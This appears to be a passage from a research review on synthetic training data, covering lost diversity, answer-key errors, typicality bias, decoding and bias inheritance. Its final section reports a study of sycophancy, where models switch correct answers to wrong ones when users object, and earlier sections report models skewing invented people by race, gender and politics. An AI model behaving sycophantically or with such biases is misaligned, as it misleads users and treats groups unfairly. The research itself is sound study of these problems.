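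The difference in meaning was much smaller. On a scale based on average embedding distance, the human answers scored 0.971 and the models' 0.951. The people and the models answered the same questions, which limited how much their answers could differ in meaning.

Schaffelder and Gatt also measured how quickly new words appear as a data set grows. They fitted the formula V(n) = K·n^β to each data set, where V(n) is the number of different words in the first n tokens and K and β are constants. Vocabulary grew much faster in the human answers, partly because they were about a third as long, so the same number of tokens covered about three times as many questions and therefore more subjects.

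They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the data: the human answers, answers from Llama alone, and answers from four models including Llama. To measure how much this changed the model's writing, they calculated the original Llama's perplexity on the new outputs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log probability per token, so a value of 1 means the original model was certain of every token. Perplexity was 1.30 for outputs without fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on Llama's answers, 1.38 after training on the four models' answers, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Llama also predicted human text better after training on the four models' answers than after training on its own.

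This suggests that several generators preserve more variety than one, though far less than people provide. However, the single generator was the student model itself. A different single generator might also have moved Llama away from its usual output, so the experiment does not show whether the added variety came from using several generators or from using generators that differ from the student.

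People wrote shorter search queries than models did in two comparisons. The university students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the synthetic ones 15.7. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found the same pattern in a smaller sample of 51 real and 31 synthetic queries.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied how the difference between real and synthetic queries affects tests of a working system, the search function of the Danish National Encyclopedia. They compared 1,000 real queries from its logs with queries GPT-5.2 wrote from the encyclopedia's articles. A typical user types only a topic, such as "human anatomy". GPT-5.2 wrote full requests, such as one asking whether impressionism differs fundamentally from earlier European painting, to be answered yes or no with a brief reason. Real queries averaged 7 words, while the paper gives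 an average of 10 to 20 for synthetic ones, which also had a richer vocabulary.

The "coverage" in the title is the share of queries for which a search finds at least one source. An ordinary search found sources for 72.2% of real queries. The other 27.8% needed a slower method, in which a language model first expands the query or drafts a hypothetical answer to search with. Hussain and Nielbo report that the synthetic queries made this method seem necessary for more than 90% of queries.

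The two percentages seem to have been calculated by different rules. When another model rewrote the synthetic queries as short keyword phrases, the slower method found sources for 32.9 percentage points more of them than ordinary search did. The slower methods reached 93% to 95% on synthetic queries, so ordinary search must have found sources for about 61% and missed about 39%. On real queries, the slower method gained only 14.2 points. The synthetic queries therefore made it look more than twice as useful as it was. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the headline comparison suggests. The gap persisted in the keyword version, so shortening the queries was not enough to make them realistic.

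### Difficulty

Model-written problems can be easier or harder than human-written ones. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) describes model-written versions of two reading tests: CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation, and DROP, which requires steps such as counting and subtraction. Models generally scored higher on the synthetic versions than on the originals. On CondaQA the ranking of the models also changed, so the two versions differed in more than difficulty.

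In Zhou and colleagues' programming study, the generated problems were on average 334 points harder on the Codeforces rating scale than the seed problems they were based on. On that scale, problems rated up to 2,000 count as easy to medium and those above 3,000 as very hard. Problems that experts considered novel were 498 points harder than their seeds, compared with only 108 points for the others. About 4.2% of the generated problems were solvable but too hard for the model that wrote them.

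The programming generator's prompt included a contest problem, which set a minimum level of complexity. A generator given only a subject has no such starting point and may write problems at a level that does not suit the intended student.

### Correctness of the answer key

An error in the answer key matters more than a dull question because the student model may learn it. In the programming study, 86% of the model's reference solutions were correct at first. The team then had the model write a second solution to each problem that tries every possibility, which is slow but less likely to be wrong. They kept a problem only if both solutions gave consistent results on a large set of tests. This raised the share of correct solutions to 94%.

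School exercises have comparable error rates after filtering. For *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), eight teachers of Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level classes in American high schools, rated 446 model-written exercises that remained after a panel of models had rejected about 36% of the candidates. The teachers rated 86.5% as good, 2.2% as factually incorrect, 3.6% as having more than one valid answer and 5.6% as confusing. They also wanted difficulty better suited to their students and more emphasis on concepts than on details. The 86.5% is approximate because most exercises had only one rater, and the two teachers who both rated 37 of them agreed that 26 were good.

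Problems written by models do worse under stricter criteria. Christ and colleagues generated 3,012 word problems with Llama 3.3 70B, and at least two teachers checked each one. A problem had to be solvable, suitable for children and relevant to the intended standard, and its worked solution had to be correct and clear. Only 1,552, or 52%, passed both the teachers' review and a further check by a language model. In a later test, 92% to 93% of problems from the GPT-4 models met all the criteria, as judged by a language model that agreed with human experts on 75% of problems.

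Models make more errors when the answers have a complicated structure. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had open models write sentences together with grammatical labels. They had to correct 1.6% of the part-of-speech labels and repair the structure of 28.4% of the diagrams showing how the words in a sentence depend on one another.

Human answer keys also have errors, though seemingly fewer. Christ and colleagues found two unsolvable problems among 1,027 from ASDIV and rewrote several others. But ASDIV is a published collection, and errors were presumably removed before its release, so the fair comparison is with model-written problems after filtering.

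### How interesting people find them

People can find model-written mathematics problems interesting, at least when the prompt asks for interesting ones. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked three models for interesting competition problems at high-school level and received 90. They removed 12 invalid problems, all from Mistral 7B, the smallest model. Thirty people interested in mathematics then rated 24 of the rest, without knowing that a model had written them. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for Mistral 7B, 62 for OpenAI's o3 and 63 for Qwen 235B, with no significant difference between them. The raters saw no human-written problems in this part of the study, so the ratings do not show which kind people prefer.

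The team also plotted embeddings of 360 problems from 12 models alongside problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. The two groups fell mostly in different regions. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, as did the two-cluster plot in the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*, and the separation could reflect phrasing as much as mathematical content.

Models are poor at predicting which of their own problems people will find interesting. On human-written problems, the models' interest ratings explained 48% to 78% of the variation in average human ratings. On model-written problems, even the best model's ratings explained only about 11%, which could be due to chance. One reason may be that reasoning models largely equate interest with difficulty. Difficulty explained at least 90% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for people.

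Zhou and colleagues found much the same with programming problems. The correlation between o3's ratings and those of human experts was 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty. Among the experts, the correlation for quality was 0.71. A developer who generates many problems and has a model choose the best is therefore unlikely to get the ones that people would choose.

Two studies compared human-written problems with model-written ones. In the larger study, Christ and colleagues gave 82 fourth-graders one problem of each kind every week for four weeks. The children did about equally well on both but preferred the model-written ones, usually because they liked the topic. The generator had been given topics that teachers knew would interest the class, so the result mainly shows the appeal of customization. In *A self-evolving multi-role collaborative framework with fine-grained difficulty guidance*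 (2026), 18 strong students compared two sets of nine calculus problems, one written by a model and one by experts. They preferred the model's set for innovation and, by a small margin, the experts' set for coverage of the subject. The study used only one set of each kind, so these preferences may not extend to other problems.

### Planned generation and gaps in human sets

Human-written sets also leave out a lot. When Christ and colleagues labeled the ASDIV problems for grades 3 to 5, they found 23 combinations of curriculum standards, most with only a few problems. Another 15 combinations suitable for word problems had none. The team filled these gaps by asking a model for about 90 problems on each combination.

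*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of planning systematic. The method, developed at the data company Scale AI, generates questions for testing systems that search a collection of documents. A model first labels the concepts in each passage, and a program groups related concepts into clusters. The program then chooses passages and decides whether to request a question that needs one fact, several independent facts, or a chain in which one fact is necessary to find the next. It also specifies the kind of user asking and the question's purpose, such as comparing two things or diagnosing a fault. It gives priority to documents that have had few questions so far. A model then writes the question, and further checks confirm that the quoted evidence exists and supports an answer.

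The team measured how varied the questions were by calculating their entropy over all combinations of purpose and evidence structure, then dividing it by the maximum possible. A score of 0 means every question is the same type, and 1 means all types are equally common. CoverSynth's questions scored 0.77 to 0.91 on five collections, compared with 0.35 to 0.70 for the reference sets. Two of the five reference sets were themselves model-written, so the clearest comparisons with people are on RepLiQA, a collection of invented documents, and TechQA, a collection of technical support notes.

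| Question set | Questions | Diversity of question types | Concept clusters with no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA, people | 685 | 0.35 | 57% |
| RepLiQA, CoverSynth | 147 | 0.77 | 2% |
| TechQA, people | 374 | 0.41 | 31% |
| TechQA, CoverSynth | 128 | 0.91 | 18% |

CoverSynth covered more of both collections with far fewer questions. Its RepLiQA questions were also much harder. In one test, all 12 search systems found every necessary document for 91% of the human questions, but for only 12% of the generated ones. The evidence attached to the generated questions was about as good as that in the human sets. Given only the passages marked as evidence, a model answered 72% of the generated TechQA questions correctly and 61% of the human ones. On RepLiQA, the figures were 91% and 90%.

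The comparison favors CoverSynth in two ways. It measures diversity with categories that the generator was designed to balance, while the human authors were not asked to balance them. Sharma and colleagues also built each of these collections from the documents that the human questions cite, then added other documents to make up 40% of the total. The human questions could not have been about the added documents, so some of the clusters are empty because of how the collections were built. CoverSynth was also not better on every measure, since on a collection of legal documents it gave repeated coverage to 76% of documents, compared with 99% for a model-written reference set.

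Even with these reservations, the result suggests that the models in the school mathematics study may have been able to write good problems about analyzing mistakes or connecting graphs to equations, but seldom did so without being asked. Tan and colleagues asked for diverse problems but let the model decide what that meant, and did not request a fixed number of each type.

Changing how many problems a model writes at once is a less dependable remedy. In Tan and colleagues' study, asking for 20 varied problems at once helped the stronger models, but Vuong (2025), in *Exploring Math Word Problem Generation With LLMs*, found the greatest diversity when models wrote one problem at a time. The results may differ because Vuong measured diversity relative to examples in the prompt. Setting a fixed quota for each problem type is more direct, but it can only fill gaps the developer has already identified.

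## Why does a model write less varied data than it learned from?

Base models already write less varied text than they learned from, and later steps reduce variety further. Fine-tuning and preference tuning concentrate probability on fewer answers, common decoding methods discard unlikely tokens, and developers often send a generator the same prompt thousands of times. Experiments have found a loss of variety at each of these stages. The best-known explanation for the effect of preference tuning is that human raters favor familiar text, but this is still partly an inference.

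### The gap in base models

In principle, pre-training should not make a model's writing less varied than its training data. If one word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time in that data and another follows it the other 30%, a perfectly trained model would give the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, because those probabilities minimize its average loss.

Actual models fall short of this. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested three families of open models whose training text is public: OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They took 20,000 short passages from that text, gave a model the first three tokens of each, and compared the next two tokens it wrote with the original two. To measure variety, they adapted the Vendi score, dividing the effective number of different passages (opening plus continuation) by the effective number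 of different openings. This removes the variety that comes from the openings alone.

| Model | Training text | Full sampling | Top-p sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 265.9 | 239.5 | 230.3 | 174.1 |
| OLMo 1B | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 339.2 | 298.4 | 284.6 | 227.4 |

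Full sampling draws from all of the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, so it shows the model's range before any decoding method restricts it. Text sampled this way scored 8% to 12% below the training text. The gap was no smaller in the larger models, so limited model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least up to about 7 billion parameters. The study does not identify the cause.

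Some of the missing variety could be noise, such as typing errors, but a count of country names suggests that useful variety is missing too. Mentions of countries in the training text were about as varied as if they were spread evenly across 54.4 countries, compared with 41.9 in text OLMo wrote with full sampling and 26.9 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. With greedy decoding, the United Kingdom and the United States each accounted for about 20% of mentions, compared with 8.4% and 4.3% in the training text.

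The size of the gap depends on the test. For OLMo with full sampling, it was 20% rather than 12% when measured with a different embedding model. It was only 1.5% when OLMo saw 32 tokens and wrote the next 16, because a long opening leaves fewer plausible continuations to miss. A detailed prompt may reduce the gap for the same reason.

### Fine-tuning and preference tuning

Turning a base model into an assistant can narrow its output much more. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) defines this kind of narrowing in general terms. Generative monoculture occurs when a chosen attribute of the text, such as the sentiment of a review, varies less in the model's output than in human text for the same task, according to a chosen measure of spread such as entropy.

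They tested this on 742 books, using ten reviews of each from the website Goodreads, which the models had probably seen in training. Each model then wrote up to ten reviews of each book. They counted the books whose reviews were overwhelmingly positive, with an average sentiment above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share was 2.8% for the human reviews, 5.9% for the base model Llama 2 13B, and 44.7% for Vicuna 13B, a version of Llama 2 with SFT. It was 82.1% for Llama 2 Chat, a version with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In RLHF, a second model learns to predict which answers raters prefer and supplies the reward.

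Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person reduced its share only to 58.1%. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat learned from different data, so the difference between them may not come from RLHF alone.

In programming, some of the narrowing was useful. Wu and colleagues compared 20 correct human solutions to each of 100 easy contest problems with 20 correct solutions from GPT-4 and from Claude 3 Sonnet. A plagiarism detector found no overlap among the human solutions to any problem but a great deal among the models' solutions. The models also used a narrower range of algorithms. But their attempts were more than twice as likely to be correct as the human ones, and their programs ran faster. Less variety may be acceptable to a developer who wants working code, but it may be a problem for one who wants a student model to learn several methods.

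*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of Tulu 3 70B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from a Llama base model, to see how each stage of training affected diversity. Each version continued poems, and the study scored diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference tuning. More than two-thirds of the total loss occurred during SFT, and preference tuning then roughly halved the diversity that remained.

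SFT does not always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the data it should match. Fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity toward the target, depending on the model and the data. The large drop in Tulu may therefore come from its particular fine-tuning data, or from the loss of off-topic text that had made the base model look diverse.

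### Typicality bias

Earlier researchers mostly attributed the narrowing caused by preference tuning to the algorithm. One such explanation is that a single reward model cannot represent raters who disagree. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the narrowing to the preference data. They argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and so rate typical answers higher than equally good unusual ones. They call this typicality bias.

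Their model of a rater's score for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to the answer, used as a measure of how typical it is. The term ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. A positive α means that raters favor more typical answers even when quality is equal.

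Preference tuning aims for a high average score while keeping the new model π close to the base model. It maximizes the average of r minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. A larger β keeps the model closer. The best possible π is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting the rater's score into this turns the typicality term into an extra power of π_ref:

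π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The noise term cancels because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Among equally good answers, the quality term cancels too, leaving the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1 and probability shifts from unlikely answers to likely ones.

For example, suppose a base model asked for a math problem chooses shopping 50% of the time, travel 30% and cooking 20%, and the problems are equally good on every topic. With γ = 2, squaring these shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives the tuned model's shares, about 66%, 24% and 11%. Sampling the topics at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect. Rare topics lose the most in proportion. If the base model also wrote about beekeeping once in 1,000 requests, the tuned model would do so about once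 in 380,000.

To test whether α is positive, the team used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

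This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the more typical one may really be more helpful. The estimates also depend on HelpSteer's rating scale and on probabilities calculated per token, so using them in the formula would not give a real model's γ.

The claim that biased ratings lead to a narrower model is a derivation that assumes training reaches the best possible π. A direct test would compare two models, one trained on preference data with the bias and one on preference data without it. The theory predicts the drop in Tulu's diversity after preference tuning, but so do other explanations. If the theory is right, shared human tastes may also be one reason different companies' models resemble one another.

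### Variety among usable outputs

A base model can seem varied partly because much of what it writes is unusable. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) used 108 programming tasks that specify the input but leave open what the program should do with it. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. They counted two valid programs as different if they returned different results for any test input.

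The valid programs from preference-tuned models were less varied, but these models wrote so many more of them that they produced more distinct valid programs overall than base models or models with SFT alone. In a hypothetical example, a base model might write 20 valid programs in 100 attempts, 18 of them distinct, while a tuned model writes 80 valid programs, 40 of them distinct. The tuned model repeats itself more but gives a developer over twice as many distinct programs. A developer who can generate many more samples and discard the invalid ones may still prefer the base model.

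### Base and instruct models as generators

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, gave the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B the same three school math problems as examples and had each write 1,000 new problems with solutions. The instruct model's problems were more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.421 compared with 0.313 for the base model's, even though the instruct model had the higher sampling temperature (1.0 compared with 0.7). The base model also wrote more varied emails and newsgroup posts.

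The base model's problems were less realistic than the instruct model's. When GPT-4o had to pick out the synthetic problem from a group with three real ones, it failed 44% of the time if the base model had written it and 51% if the instruct model had. The BARE (Base-Refine) method therefore has a base model write each item and an instruct model correct and improve it. The instruct model's changes left the diversity of the math problems almost unchanged.

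They then fine-tuned a small student, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K.

| Source of the problems | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 21.8% |
| Llama instruct | 17.8% |
| Llama base | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| People (GSM8K training set) | 26.6% |
| Llama instruct, refined by Llama instruct | 25.4% |
| Llama base, refined by Llama instruct | 29.8% |
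| Llama instruct, refined by GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Llama base, refined by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

In each of the three matched comparisons, the student was 4 to 5 points more accurate when the base model, rather than the instruct model, wrote the first version of the problems. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points because the test has 500 problems, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing than any single difference. Refinement raised accuracy even more, but it also changed the solutions, which may be why three of the four refined sets beat the human one.

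On two question-answering tasks and one programming task, however, students trained on the 70B instruct model's unrefined data did as well as those trained on the base model's, or slightly better.

### Decoding

Many systems restrict which tokens a model can generate. In top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, the program keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08 and p is 0.9, the program drops the third and rescales the others to 0.76 and 0.24. The third token can then never appear at that point, no matter how many samples the developer takes.

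The restriction applies at every token, so its effects build up. If it removes an average of 5% of the probability at each step, only about 0.6% (0.95^100) of 100-token texts sampled without the restriction would contain no excluded token.

Wu and Farnia isolated this effect by having the same models continue the same openings under each method. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 widened the gap with the training text from 8–12% to 12–16%, and greedy decoding widened it to 31–35%. Decoding is therefore a demonstrated cause of narrowing, and developers who run their own generator can easily change the decoding method.

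### Repeated prompts and examples

A model that gets 1,000 separate requests for a math problem has no record of its previous answers, unlike a person, who would remember the earlier problems and tire of repeating a topic. If the model chooses shopping as the topic 66% of the time, it will write about 660 shopping problems. Repeating the prompt neither narrows the model's probabilities nor corrects their skew toward shopping.

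A model can give the same answer almost every time, even when the prompt calls for choosing equally among several options. Slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for diversifying model output, describe a model that answered "rock" 99 times out of 100 when asked to play rock paper scissors. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should be equally likely, more than 94% of separate requests produced the same option.

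The models often have the information needed to give more varied answers. When asked repeatedly to name a US state, they mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. But when Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

When a model is asked for several items at once, the earlier items are in its context as it writes the later ones. In a test by the same team, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition problems, another model solved them, and three small models trained on the results. The small models' average accuracy was 32.8% before training, 30.6% after training on problems written one per request, and 34.3% after training on problems written five at a time. Asking for a probability with each problem raised it to 36.1%.

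Letting a model see what it has already written does not always help. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write math problems one after another, each different from the previous ones, the average similarity between problems fell only from 0.427 to 0.398, and the accuracy of the student model trained on them fell from 22% to 17%.

Examples in the prompt can also restrict what a generator writes, because it tends to imitate them. On a programming task, the Llama base model repeated phrases from its three examples so often that its output was less varied than the instruct model's. In another test, every prompt to the instruct model contained three math problems drawn from pools of different sizes. The student's accuracy rose from 17.8% with a pool of three problems to 33.4% with a pool of 3,000, and a pool of about 100 was enough for most of the gain. Since the number of examples per prompt stayed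 the same, the improvement must have come from varying the examples between requests.

It is less clear that the larger pool worked by making the problems more varied. In a separate comparison, changing the examples made GPT-4o's emails less alike but its math problems slightly more alike. A larger pool also brings in more human-written material, which could help the student in other ways.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

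Raising the temperature can increase variety. In the topic example, a temperature of 2 would reverse the effect of γ = 2 and restore the original 50%, 30% and 20%. But temperature applies to every token, so raising it also makes errors more likely where only one choice is correct.

A developer who raises the temperature to get more varied topics also gets more arithmetic errors. Suppose a solution has 20 tokens where only one choice is correct, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 each time and a single wrong one 0.01. At a temperature of 1, all 20 are correct 82% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the probability of each correct token falls to about 0.91, and all 20 are correct only 15% of the time.

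Wu and colleagues observed this loss of quality in the book reviews. They counted a review as valid if its perplexity was at most 20, which excludes incoherent text. With full sampling, 99.8% of Llama 2 Chat's reviews were valid at a temperature of 1.0, but only 51.2% at 1.5. Adding top-p sampling with p = 0.9 raised the second figure to 99.4% by discarding the unlikely tokens that the higher temperature made more common.

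Raising the sampling temperature can make a model's output as varied as its training data, but some of the added variety may be of a kind that the data did not contain. Wu and Farnia had to raise OLMo's temperature to about 1.9 for its output to reach the diversity score of its training data. At that setting, about 7% of the output fell outside the range of the real continuations, and the output was less predictable than real text, as measured by a separate language model.

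For some prompts, no practical temperature is high enough to make the output varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports log-probability differences of more than 14 between options, which means odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 halves a difference of 14 to 7, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

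## Which biases pass from the model that writes the data to the model trained on it?

A bias here is a systematic tilt in facts, opinions, style or the treatment of groups that a student model acquires from its generator. Some tilts are visible in the data, such as news stories mostly set on one continent, and developers can count and correct them. Others do not show up in any single example. A student can become quicker to give in to a mistaken user, or develop a preference for wolves, after training on text that shows neither trait.

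### Places, groups and viewpoints

When a prompt names only a topic, the generator tends to fill in everything else with the same defaults. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write news articles on 26 topics in the style of *The New York Times*. A classifier estimated that 68.01% of them were about North America and 0.69% about Africa. The newspaper's own articles also lean heavily toward North America, so part of this imbalance reflects the source. But on tennis, ChatGPT's articles favored Oceania over North America, the opposite of the real ones.

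The team then had a program add a random continent, subtopic, length and writing style to each prompt. This roughly balanced the locations. A small classifier trained on the new articles identified topics with 81.3% accuracy, compared with 75.5% when trained on articles from the simple prompts and 83.8% when trained on real articles. Because the program varied all four attributes at once, the gain does not show how much the location imbalance alone had lowered accuracy.

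Newer models also have biases. For *The Personality Trap* (2026), Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked each model to invent a person to match each set. The questionnaire did not mention race, politics or religion. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Share of invented people | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
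| White | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Conservative | 0.12% | 0% |
| Progressive | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Women | 25.7% | 90.8% |
| LGBTQ+ | 29.9% | 0.1% |

At 0.12%, about one person in 826 is conservative. The two models agree on race but differ sharply on gender and sexuality, so a developer who switches generators may replace one bias with another. GPT-4o also linked groups to traits. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and disregard for convention, its share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89%. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem also appears in *Privasis* (2026), a large collection of invented personal records that has too few East Asian and Latin American people compared with real populations.

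Simulated people's opinions can be tilted even when their demographics are correct. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues took age, sex, race and state from US census data and had models add increasing amounts of detail about each person. A model then voted as that person in a simulated presidential election. The more detail the generator had invented, the further left the vote moved, until every state voted Democratic. The census attributes and the voting model stayed the same, so the invented detail must have caused the shift.

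*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model learns from generated text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human-written biographies mixed with 5% to 50% of the model's own text. The trained model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for everyone, with larger increases for men.

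Most of the prompts deliberately asked for biased text, but one version had no gender cues. With that prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, yet the gap still widened in men's favor. Including as many women as men in the data, or even more, therefore does not guarantee equal treatment. The direction of the effect also depends on the model. When the team replaced half of a much larger human-written set with synthetic text and trained GPT-4o-mini on it, recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. They suggest this happened because of GPT-4o-mini's earlier training in fairness, but did not test this.

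### How repeated training amplifies a tilt

An imbalance in the training data grows from one round of training to the next when each generator exaggerates whatever is already common, as preference tuning and restrictive decoding tend to do. If every model reproduced the proportions in its training data exactly, the imbalance would persist without growing. If 60% of the engineers in a data set are men and each generator squares the odds, as γ = 2 did for math topics in the typicality example, men make up 69% of engineers after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

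Fresh human data limits this growth. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) considers a model that is retrained as m new human-labeled examples and k model-labeled ones arrive. If no trained model exceeds the bias of its training data by more than δ, the total increase is at most

δ(m + k)/m

With equal numbers of human and model-labeled examples, the limit on the excess is 2δ. For example, if half the previous excess carries over each time and training adds another δ, the total goes from δ to 1.5δ to 1.75δ and approaches 2δ. With nine model-labeled examples for every human one, the limit is 10δ, and with no human examples there is no limit. The paper also found that toxicity and repetition were much more stable when a model sampled its text than when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

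In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran such a loop with a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, the latest model wrote a new set of biographies and was then trained on it. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones from three examples.

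To measure bias, the team compared how often the model identified the right profession for men and for women. They squared the difference for each profession and averaged the results, so a higher gap score means less equal treatment. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question.

| Round | Gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gap, new biographies | MMLU |
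|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The first round supports the paper's main claim that bias grows before a model visibly loses ability. Existing associations grew stronger, as the model became relatively better at recognizing female nurses and male professors. The later rounds are harder to interpret because the model was also losing knowledge. With new biographies, the gap shrank again as MMLU accuracy fell to chance, so a small gap can mean that the model has become bad at the task for everyone.

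Proskurina and colleagues stress that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over the five rounds of continued biographies, which could hide the growing bias from a developer. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows that the synthetic text became easier to predict, not that the model got better at predicting human text.

The bias-inheritance experiments by Li and colleagues had similar results. Over repeated rounds of training on half synthetic data, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy eventually declined for both. Rare content can also disappear over successive generations, sometimes without changing a group's total share. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports this in image models, which kept producing bags but fewer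 typical ones.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Sycophantic agreement means abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced it through the training of the 7-billion-parameter instruct version of Olmo 3. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or citing a textbook. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

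The rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after preference tuning and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came during preference tuning, so the team examined that stage. Its data came mainly from two sources of 125,000 pairs each. One source preferred answers from Qwen3 32B to those from Qwen3 0.6B, the pairing described earlier. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The team trained new versions of Olmo 3 on each source separately, then on answers from other pairs of models.

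| Preference data used after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Full Olmo 3 set | 31.6% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B preferred to Qwen3 32B | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B preferred to OLMo 2 7B | 11.9% |

The data contained no obvious source of sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and the model never wrongly gave in. Another language model judged that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a user's opinion. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

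Blank and colleagues explain the transfer by what preference tuning optimizes. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If model C writes all the preferred answers and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

This is high for text that C is much more likely to write than R. The student therefore moves toward whatever distinguishes C from R, including habits that never appear in the training examples.

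The theory predicts that a student's sycophancy depends more on the ratio of its two teachers' sycophancy rates than on the level of either. Qwen3 32B gave in only 13.6% of the time, but that was 22.5 times the rate of Qwen3 0.6B, and the student trained on this pair became far more sycophantic than either teacher. OLMo 2 32B gave in more often, at 27.1%, but less often than OLMo 2 7B, at 46.4%, and the rate of the student trained on that pair barely changed. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

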